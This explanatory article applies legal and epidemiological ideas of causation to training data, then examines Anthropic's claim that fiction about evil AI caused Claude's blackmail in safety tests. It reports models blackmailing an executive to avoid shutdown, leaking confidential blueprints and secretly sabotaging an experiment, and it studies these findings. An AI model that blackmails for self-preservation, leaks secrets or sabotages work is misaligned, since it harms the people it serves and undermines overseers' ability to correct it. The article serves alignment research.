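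### Narrowing the range

Facts about the particular case can greatly change the probability. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, patients chose whether to take the drug, and half did. Of every 1,000 who took it, 2 died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who didn't.

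The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 28 of every 2,000 patients would die. But 28 die among the 1,000 who avoid it. So none of the 1,000 who take the drug would have died without it, and the probability that it caused each of the two deaths among them is 100%. Similarly, a fraction from a developer's test may be badly wrong for a lie told in ordinary use, where people choose their own models and prompts.

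Measured characteristics of the cases can also help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used them to derive narrower bounds than Tian and Pearl's. Suppose that half of the questions are tempting and half are not, with these invented rates:

| Questions | Rate with the text | Rate without it | Attributable fraction | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting | 80% | 60% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
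| Not tempting | 10% | 2% | 80% | 80% to 100% |
| All | 45% | 31% | 31% | 31% to 56% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the upper bound has fallen from 100% to 56%. Knowing which kind of question led to the bad answer improves the estimate further. If the question wasn't a tempting one, the model would probably have behaved well without the text, even though the overall fraction is below a third.

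AI researchers can also put the exact prompt to a second model trained without the text. If both models always give their most probable answer, the result for that pair is yes or no. But another training run might have produced a different second model. If the developer trains ten models without the text and seven of them give a harmless answer to the prompt, PN is about 70%, with a wide margin of error.

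Most assistants choose their words partly at random, so PN for a randomly chosen answer depends partly on the arbitrary way the software turns random numbers into answers. Tian and Pearl's approach treats whatever is uncertain about a case as fixed but unknown, like a patient's genes, so here the random number stays fixed while the training data changes. Suppose that on one prompt a model trained with the text lies 80% of the time and a model trained without it lies 60% of the time, and that a random number between 0 and 1 decides each answer. If the first model lies when the number is below 0.8 and the second when it is below 0.6, a quarter of the first model's lies would not have occurred without the text. If the second model instead lies when the number is above 0.4, the share is half, although both models lie as often as before.

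### "More likely than not"

A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. According to Green and colleagues, some American courts have turned this into a rule about relative risk. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, the attributable fraction is above 50%, and these courts let a jury find that the exposure caused the claimant's illness. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling that applied this reasoning to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. Other courts treat a doubled risk as one piece of evidence among several.

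Green and colleagues list the assumptions behind the rule. The study must be sound, and the claimant must resemble the people in it. The exposure must not bring forward cases that would have occurred anyway, protect some people, or interact with another cause. Resemblance matters because a relative risk is an average. In one example they cite, a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in a tenth of the population with a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The attributable fraction is 80% for the first group and 9% for the second.

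Ruling out other causes can also change the result. If genes account for half of the cases that occur without the exposure, and the claimant tests negative for those genes, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough. The same reasoning works for a model. Suppose that 20 of the 31 bad answers given without the text about AI came from prompts that asked for bad behaviour. If the disputed answer came from an ordinary prompt, and the text's 14 extra bad answers all did too, the fraction rises from 14/45 (31%) to 14/25 (56%).

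Epidemiologists object to reversing the rule and taking a fraction below one half to show that causation was improbable. Broadbent (2015) argues in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that a relative risk gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. With a relative risk of 20, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's lung cancer is at least 95%. If the relative risk is below 2, the probability may still exceed 50%, but the epidemiological evidence alone can't show whether it does.

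The fraction may be too low for two reasons. The exposure may prevent some cases, as in Tian and Pearl's analysis. It may also have caused some cases that would have occurred without it, which the etiologic fraction counts and PN leaves out. Because of these cases, Greenland and Robins say the excess fraction is biased against the claimant when a law requires a probability of causation above 50%.

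Tortini replies that such objections may be true, but that the burden of proof is still on the claimant. That is a good answer for a court that has to decide who wins, but losing a case for lack of proof doesn't show that the exposure probably had no effect. A developer with an attributable fraction of 31% could say that nobody has proved the text caused a particular answer, but not that the text probably didn't cause it.

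British courts have insisted less on doubling. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd* (2011), a company argued that it wasn't liable for a worker's mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, because it had not doubled her exposure. It had increased her exposure by only 18%, according to UKSC Blog. If risk is proportional to exposure, the attributable fraction is 18/118, or about 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the company liable, under a special rule for mesothelioma. According to Law Gazette's *Negligence*, judges devised the rule because the biology was too uncertain for any claimant to prove causation in the usual way.

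There is also a dispute over whether statistics alone can ever be enough. *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof* argues that they can in principle, but that a judge should consider the weight of the evidence as well as the probability it suggests. In a claim about training data, a fraction of 60% from one pair of training runs would have much less weight than the same fraction from ten pairs.

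A threshold also means that a company may have to pay for every case if its product slightly more than doubles a risk, but for none if the increase is slightly smaller. Greenland and Robins discuss a proposal by the US senator Orrin Hatch to pay each exposed person the attributable fraction of their loss instead. With a fraction of 31%, someone who lost $10,000 would receive $3,100. This avoids the jump at 50%, but it underpays people as a group if the exposure harmed more of them than the number of excess cases.

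### The same output with two references

The doubling rule can lead to opposite verdicts on the same output, depending on the reference corpus. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, using the filtered corpus as the reference gives a relative risk of 45/31, or 1.45, well below 2. The rate was 9% with the corpus that included documents about well-behaved AI, and using that corpus as the reference gives a relative risk of 5 and a PN between 80% and 100%.

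Any reference corpus that brought the rate below 22.5% would pass the test. Critics of the training data could therefore look for such a corpus, while its defenders could choose one that barely changes the rate. Their verdicts would be compatible because they rest on different comparisons. They would appear to conflict only if both sides left out the comparison and said just that the training data did or did not cause the output.

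### What law and philosophy add

Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for that conduct. PN is the probability that this condition is met. The standard objection is a case in which two fires reach a house together. Either fire alone would have burned the house down, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Likewise, if two collections of robot stories were each enough to teach a model to lie, neither would count as a cause of its lying.

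When applying the but-for test to a language model's output, it seems better to describe the harm broadly and either treat duplicate causes as an exception or test them as a group. Defenders of the test can argue that a more precise description solves the problem, since the house would have burned slightly differently without one of the fires. But removing almost any training document could change the exact wording of a lie, so thousands of irrelevant documents would count as causes of it.

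Another test, designed for duplicate causes, comes from an idea that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out in 1959. Richard Wright developed it in 1985 as the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that condition. Each fire passes because it belongs to such a set that doesn't include the other fire. If 250 planted documents are enough to teach a behaviour and the corpus contains 500, each of the 500 passes too. Green and colleagues define causation in nearly the same way, and the component causes in Rothman and Greenland's account of disease follow the same logic.

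The two tests can give different figures for the same rates. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) uses a model by the psychologist Patricia Cheng in which causes act independently and each is sometimes enough to produce the effect. In this model, the formula that courts use gives the probability that the exposure alone caused the harm. For leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah who were heavily exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, the formula gives 37.6%.

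Under Cheng's model, rates of 45% and 31% imply that the text about AI is enough to produce a bad answer on about 20% of questions. On 14% it is the only sufficient cause, and on the other 6% something else would also have been enough. The text is therefore to blame for 31% of the bad answers (14/45) under the but-for test and 45% (about 20/45) under the NESS test. This overlap hardly matters in the Utah figures because leukaemia is so rare, but it matters for a behaviour as common as this one.

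One objection to the NESS test is that it finds too many causes. The model couldn't have told a lie in English without learning English, so grammar books and recipes may count as causes along with the robot stories. Wright replies that the test is meant to identify causes, and that deciding which of them make someone responsible is a separate step. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the test to decide between blaming the people who wrote the stories and blaming the developer.

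The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that causal claims have four terms instead of two. In his account, one event rather than an alternative causes one outcome rather than another. An example is "The unfiltered corpus, rather than the filtered one, caused the model to lie rather than tell the truth." If the comparison is instead with a corpus full of good examples, the claim is different and may be true when the first is false. The alternative outcome also matters, because a document might explain why a model lied about money rather than about a deadline without explaining why it lied at all.

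On Schaffer's view, the speaker chooses the question, but once the alternatives are fixed, the facts determine the answer. For example, how often a filtered model lies doesn't depend on which alternative the speaker prefers. This is a good reply to the objection that the view makes causation depend on the speaker, who can choose whichever alternative gives the desired answer. But the view doesn't provide a reason to choose one alternative over another when people disagree about which matters.

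Psychological research suggests how people usually choose a comparison. In 2009, Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discussed an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to take an important message. People were much more willing to say that the professor caused the problem, although both had done the same thing. Hitchcock and Knobe argued that when someone breaks a norm, this leads people to imagine what would have happened if nobody had broken it.

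Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people were just expressing blame by using a story in which a doctor wrongly approves a drug, a pharmacist properly approves it too, and the patient recovers. There is no harm to blame anyone for, but people still tended to see the doctor's decision as the cause. This supports Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation of how people talk about causes, but doesn't settle how people ought to talk about them.

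### Authors, developers and users

Each comparison draws attention to whoever could have brought about the alternative. In a hypothetical case, a user tells a model to win a negotiation at any cost, and the model lies in 40% of trials with that instruction. Researchers then estimate how often it would have lied under four alternatives.

| Alternative | Party it points to | Rate of lying | Attributable fraction |
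|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had written the robot stories | Authors | 25% | 38% |
| The developer had used a feasible filter | Developer | 30% | 25% |
| The developer had added many examples of honest AI | Developer | 8% | 80% |
| The user had given an ordinary instruction | User | 4% | 90% |

Under the doubling rule, the user would be liable but the authors would not. The developer's liability depends on whether its task was to filter out bad text or to add good text.

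The 38% makes the case against the authors look stronger than it is. The figure is for all of them together, and the rate might not have changed if any one author had written nothing. They did not act as a group, and few could have foreseen that a company would train a model on their novels. The developer chose the corpus and could have tested the result. Its strongest defence is that a feasible filter would have missed many of the stories, which is why the second rate is higher than the first.

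The user's 90% depends on the unusual instruction. If the model had told the same lie in response to an ordinary request, the user's actual request would already be ordinary use, so the fraction for the user would be zero. If a company that built a product on the model wrote the instruction without the user's knowledge, the comparison points to that company instead.

Public warnings can also shift blame. Broadbent criticises the South Korean Supreme Court for finding that tobacco companies did not need to give stronger warnings because smokers already knew the dangers. Much of that knowledge came from epidemiologists, so their work protected the companies. An AI developer could similarly argue that users had read about models that lie. But the developer would also have learned of the risk from the same research, and was in a better position to act on it.

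When two parties contribute to the same harm, measurement can't determine how much each should pay. For lung cancers that required both smoking and asbestos, Greenland and Robins describe dividing the compensation as a legal problem, and note that the party responsible for the asbestos usually paid all of it. A court could likewise make a developer pay all the compensation for a lie that required both the robot stories and a careless instruction, but it could not derive that decision from an attributable fraction.

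### Whether norms should choose the reference

One view is that norms should determine the comparison when the purpose is to assign blame. Courts do this in negligence cases. If a speeding driver hits a child, they ask whether the driver would have hit the child at the speed limit, since the driver had no duty to stay off the road. By the same reasoning, a developer should answer for the difference between its corpus and one a careful developer would have used. Comparing its corpus with one from a world without science fiction would hold the developer to a standard it could never have met.

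The opposing view is that the reference should be whatever reveals most about how the behaviour arose, because norms can hide causes. If developers have no duty to filter out robot stories, the norm-based reference is the actual corpus, so R1 equals R0 and the attributable fraction is zero. The stories would then count as having caused nothing, whatever an experiment showed. If a new law required filtering, the stories would count as a cause even though the model had not changed.

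Hitchcock and Knobe offer a partial answer: attention to broken norms is useful because it directs people to things worth changing. That is often true, but the experiment by Tice and colleagues is a counterexample. No norm required developers to add documents about well-behaved AI, yet adding them lowered the rate of bad choices much more than filtering did, so people who looked only for broken norms would have missed the most effective change.

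However, requiring the reference to be informative doesn't identify a single corpus either, and some informative comparisons have little to do with blame. Comparison with a model trained on no English would show that English was necessary for the lie, but nobody would blame the lie on the inclusion of English in the training data.

The two views conflict less if measurement comes first. Researchers can choose several reference corpora based on what they can learn from each, and publish the rate for each one. Those rates don't depend on anyone's duties. A court or regulator can then decide which corpus the developer ought to have used, and say why. If the court or regulator decided first, researchers might not measure the rates for the other corpora, and people who disagreed with the decision would have nothing to check.

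A developer's duty also depends on what it could have known. A company that trained its model before anyone had tested documents about well-behaved AI could hardly have had a duty to add them, even though the comparison with 9% correctly describes what the documents would have achieved. The same comparison is a more reasonable standard for a company training a small model today, but it is still doubtful for a large model, because in OpenAI's replication the benefit mostly disappeared outside multiple-choice questions.

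## The claim that stories about evil AI made Claude blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the "original source" of Claude's blackmail attempts in safety tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Palat quotes the statement, which the company posted on X, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic specified a behaviour and an exposure, but no reference corpus.

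### The blackmail test

The blackmail comes from *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a language model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. In the main version, its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is moving towards a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will shut Alex down that day and replace it with a model that has the opposite goals. They also show that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to make milder options look hopeless. For example, colleagues have already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind.

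Another version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict. Alex had no assigned goal, and the new model shared its priorities. The researchers tested 16 models, running each one 100 times per version. These are the blackmail rates for five of them:

| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
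| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |

In a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Removing both prevented all of the blackmail, so in that sense the scenario accounts for 100% of it. Training data could still be a cause, because the shares attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

The models also differ in what triggers their blackmail. If the threat stays in place, removing the goal conflict prevents only 10% of Opus 4's blackmail, but 68% of Sonnet 4's and all of GPT-4.1's. An explanation based on self-preservation fits Opus 4 better than it fits the other two.

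### How the press reported it

Several news headlines made Anthropic's claim sound firmer than it was. TechCrunch's headline, as it appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, presented a belief as a finding, although the article below it kept the words "We believe". Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), did the same, although the article reports what the company "says it thinks".

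The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) went further in the article itself, stating that "Claude did what the stories said it would do". It listed Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000 among the sources, though neither of Anthropic's two blog posts on the research mentions them. Much later, the article called the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

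Anthropic contributed to the confusion. It published a short post for the public and a longer technical one, and the short post doesn't mention hostile portrayals of AI. According to a comment on the critical essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, the company's thread on X linked to the short post first and to the technical one only at the end.

### Three hypotheses

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical post, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

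- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it.
- It had spread from some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities.
- Safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with almost nothing about agents that use tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

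This explanation makes two claims. The first is that the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training failed to remove it. The second is that the source within the pretraining data was fiction about badly behaved AI. Almost all the evidence concerns the first claim. The technical post covers the second in a single sentence, which says the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

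### What each result compares

The results come from different models and tests, and press reports sometimes mixed them up. IFLScience, for instance, described the effect of changing the AI's name as a change in blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues measured that effect in a test about sabotaging cancer research.

| Result | Model and test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| More misalignment when the AI isn't called Claude | Claude Sonnet 4, research sabotage | The same model, called Claude |
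| Less misalignment after 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI | Model not stated, several tests | The same training without the stories |
| Blackmail down from 65% to 19% after constitution documents and stories | Model not stated, blackmail | Training without those texts |
| Misalignment down from 22% to about 1% after 3 million tokens of ethical advice | Claude Sonnet 4, average of three tests | The same model without the advice |
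| Only a slight fall in misalignment during post-training focused on alignment | A smaller, Haiku-class model, tests of agentic misalignment | The same model before that training |

None of these comparisons involves a model trained without the hostile stories. The technical post's long appendix doesn't report one either. It mostly contains prompts, sample answers and descriptions of how the researchers generated text.

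The name test changes only the prompt, so the weights and training data are the same on both sides of the comparison. It suggests that Anthropic's safety training is partly tied to the name Claude and has less effect when the model plays someone else. That matters for the blackmail test, where the AI is called Alex. But the name test doesn't show what behavior the model turns to when the safety training has less effect, or where it learned that behavior. Misalignment was also still quite high under the name Claude.

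In the first story experiment, the researchers had a pretrained model write fiction about AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then fine-tuned it on general chat transcripts. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests, so the model didn't improve just by memorising the right answers. However, the baseline model was trained on nothing in place of the stories. A third model trained on 14 million tokens of neutral fiction would have shown whether the AI characters mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say they are still unsure which features of such stories are necessary.

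The fall from 65% to 19% came from a much larger collection of fiction and documents about the constitution. If the enriched corpus is the reference, the attributable fraction is (65 − 19)/65, or 71%, which is the share of blackmail that the added text prevented. A different mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from just over 60% to 25%, which gives a fraction of about 60%. Neither figure can be the share that hostile fiction caused, because the amount of hostile fiction in the original pretraining data was the same whichever mixture the researchers added.

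If removing all the hostile stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 60%, the stories' attributable fraction would be 8%. If it lowered the rate to 5%, the fraction would be 92%. Every result in the technical post is compatible with either outcome.

The experiment with ethical advice shows the same problem more clearly. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI always behaved well. Average misalignment across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%, and increasing that dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

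They then matched that last result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Misalignment was much higher, at 19%, when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

These conversations aren't stories about AI. If a successful remedy revealed the original cause, we would have to conclude that Claude misbehaved because it had given too little ethical advice. That is true in one sense, since an absence can be a cause, but it is different from the claim that stories about evil AI made Claude blackmail.

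### How well the evidence locates the cause in pretraining

The first part of the explanation has better support. The models in the document experiments had been through pretraining and some fine-tuning on general chat, but not Anthropic's full post-training. Without the added documents, they still blackmailed more than 60% of the time. Full post-training therefore isn't necessary for the behaviour. (The chat transcripts came from a production training run, so they may have passed on some habits from later training.)

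Anthropic's short public post, *Teaching Claude why*, adds the experiment in the last row of the table. The company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a Haiku-class model, and misalignment fell slightly, then levelled off. This matches the statement that post-training made the behaviour neither worse nor much better.

But that experiment used mainly alignment data. It is good evidence against the first hypothesis, that training for good behaviour had backfired, and much weaker evidence against the second, which concerns the rest of post-training. Ruling out the second would require a similar run with the coding and other capability tasks used to train Claude 4. The experiment also used a smaller model than Opus 4, which had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model. The technical post reports no training experiments on Opus 4.

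### Other explanations

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* accepts that the behaviour probably came from pretraining, but objects to inferring from this that text about evil AI was the cause. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) The piece suggests that Claude may have learned from stories about people instead. Human fiction contains plenty of blackmail, and the test resembles a thriller in which an employee who is about to lose their job discovers the boss's secret. Training on many stories about kind AI could have overwhelmed that pattern even if stories about hostile AI had played no part in it.

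The essay also offers an explanation that doesn't involve fiction. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may have given Claude a weak tendency to seek power, and Claude could infer from its general knowledge that blackmail would work. Anthropic's experiments give some support to the idea that models were reasoning towards a goal. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asked for confidential blueprints, and the emails guaranteed that the AI would not be replaced. All 16 models leaked the blueprints at least some of the time when the company's direction conflicted with their assigned goal. Opus 4 did so in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

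Self-preservation can't explain those leaks. It better explains Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate in the version with a threat but no assigned goal. Models sometimes wrote there that self-preservation was critical, but they also gave other reasons, such as distrust of Johnson because of the affair. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, so it is weak evidence about causes. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore treat it cautiously and also look at how behaviour changes in similar scenarios. They found newer models defying instructions for quite different apparent reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, secretly sabotaged a simulated experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run they describe in detail, it had objected that the experiment would leave a model unable to withdraw consent.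 Even if hostile fiction explains the blackmail, it may not explain cases like this.

The design of the scenario is another possible cause. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. It also acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because the emails mention it so prominently. A short addition to the main prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from 0% to 12%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained several models from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and ran a slightly modified version of the scenario on them and the original. None of the models blackmailed anyone.

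Most of these models have probably learned from similar fiction, so the fiction alone isn't enough to produce blackmail, though it could still be necessary.

Another result seems to count against the idea that Claude was acting out a story. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being evaluated. If it was acting out a story, we might have expected more blackmail when it recognised the scenario as fiction. A defender of the idea could reply that a model absorbed in a role would treat the role's world as real, while a model that notices a test also notices that someone is checking its behaviour. Both readings are possible, so this result doesn't settle much.

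### The best case for Anthropic's reading

A commenter who defended Anthropic under the essay pointed out that why the original Claude blackmailed and how to stop it are separate questions. Ethical advice may be the better remedy even if hostile text was the cause. On this view, the story experiments help explain why Claude blackmailed, because they show that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its behavior and that the effect survives later training.

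Other results fit this account. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and related misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were only about difficult conversations. Blackmail kept falling as the collection of constitution documents grew to 350 million tokens. In the Haiku-class model, versions that started out better aligned than others remained so throughout reinforcement learning. We would also expect the name effect if Claude draws on general ideas about AI when it plays a different AI.

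The closest direct evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% by filtering text about AI out of the training data. They did not test their small models for blackmail, but the result makes it more likely that training a model on text about AI has some effect on how it behaves as an AI.

This evidence makes hostile portrayals of AI a plausible contributor to the blackmail. It doesn't support calling them "the original source", which suggests that there would have been little or no blackmail without them. The evidence is equally compatible with that and with a small contribution.

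### Training runs that would test the claim

A direct test needs a model that never learned from the hostile text, and comparisons that separate that text from its closest substitutes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a method that would suit this. To train the filtered model, it left harmful documents in the data but masked the loss on them, so the model received them as input but did not learn to predict them. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore received the same batches in the same order, followed by identical post-training.

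A developer could use masking to train five models:

| Run | Text masked | What a large fall in blackmail would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (This run supplies R1) |
| 2 | Text that portrays AI as evil or bent on self-preservation | Hostile portrayals matter, if run 3 shows no similar fall |
| 3 | The same amount of neutral text about AI | Any text about AI matters, or the amount of training does |
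| 4 | Stories in which people use blackmail or coercion to protect themselves | Writing about people matters |
| 5 | The texts masked in runs 2 and 4 | Either kind of text is enough, if runs 2 and 4 show no fall |

If blackmail stayed common in all five runs, the best remaining explanations would be goal-directed reasoning, cues in the scenario and other parts of training. If the rates in runs 1 to 3 were instead 65%, 40% and 64%, the attributable fraction for hostile portrayals would be (65 − 40)/65, or 38%. Hostile portrayals would then be an important cause, though most of the blackmail would remain without them.

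The choice of post-training matters as much as the masking. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. With current post-training, R1 would probably be zero too, so there would be no blackmail to explain. The experiment should therefore use Claude 4's post-training, including its capability tasks. The corpus should also date from before around June 2025, because later web text includes many reports of Claude blackmailing Kyle Johnson. Kutasov and colleagues took a similar precaution by using models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenario.

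Each model should face the original scenario, versions with the threat or the goal conflict removed, and new scenarios that nobody has tuned to a particular model. The new scenarios are important because Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after training on similar situations, but still misbehaved in unfamiliar ones much more often than Opus 4.5. The developer should also vary the AI's name. If Anthropic is right about what the model falls back on, masking the hostile text should help more when the AI is called Alex than when it is called Claude.

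Results could also differ by chance, so each corpus would need at least three runs, or fifteen in total. The models would also have to be capable enough to recognise that the affair gives them leverage, which probably rules out the cheapest ones. The full experiment would therefore be very expensive for anyone except a large developer.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do part of it with less compute. In this method, called grafting, researchers train a base model on new documents, work out how its weights changed, and add the same change to the finished assistant. This approximates adding the documents before post-training, without repeating the post-training. It has worked on models with up to 284 billion parameters. Researchers could graft hostile AI stories onto one copy of an assistant, human blackmail stories onto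 another and neutral AI stories onto a third, and see which copy blackmails more.

Grafting can only add text, though, so it would show the effect of more hostile fiction on a model that has already learned from plenty of it. A negative result would also be hard to interpret. When Nutter and colleagues planted four behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted models initially averaged 42.5 out of 100 for how strongly they showed them, compared with 74.6 for models trained on the documents in the usual way.

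Minder and colleagues give another reason not to rely on late additions. They added short comments, written from the viewpoint of an assistant with good values, to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. In tests of risky choices by AI, models that had these comments from the start did better than models that had them only at the end of pretraining. The gap grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones. If hostile stories work in a similar way, most of their effect may come from early in training, and we could detect it only by comparison with a model pretrained without them.
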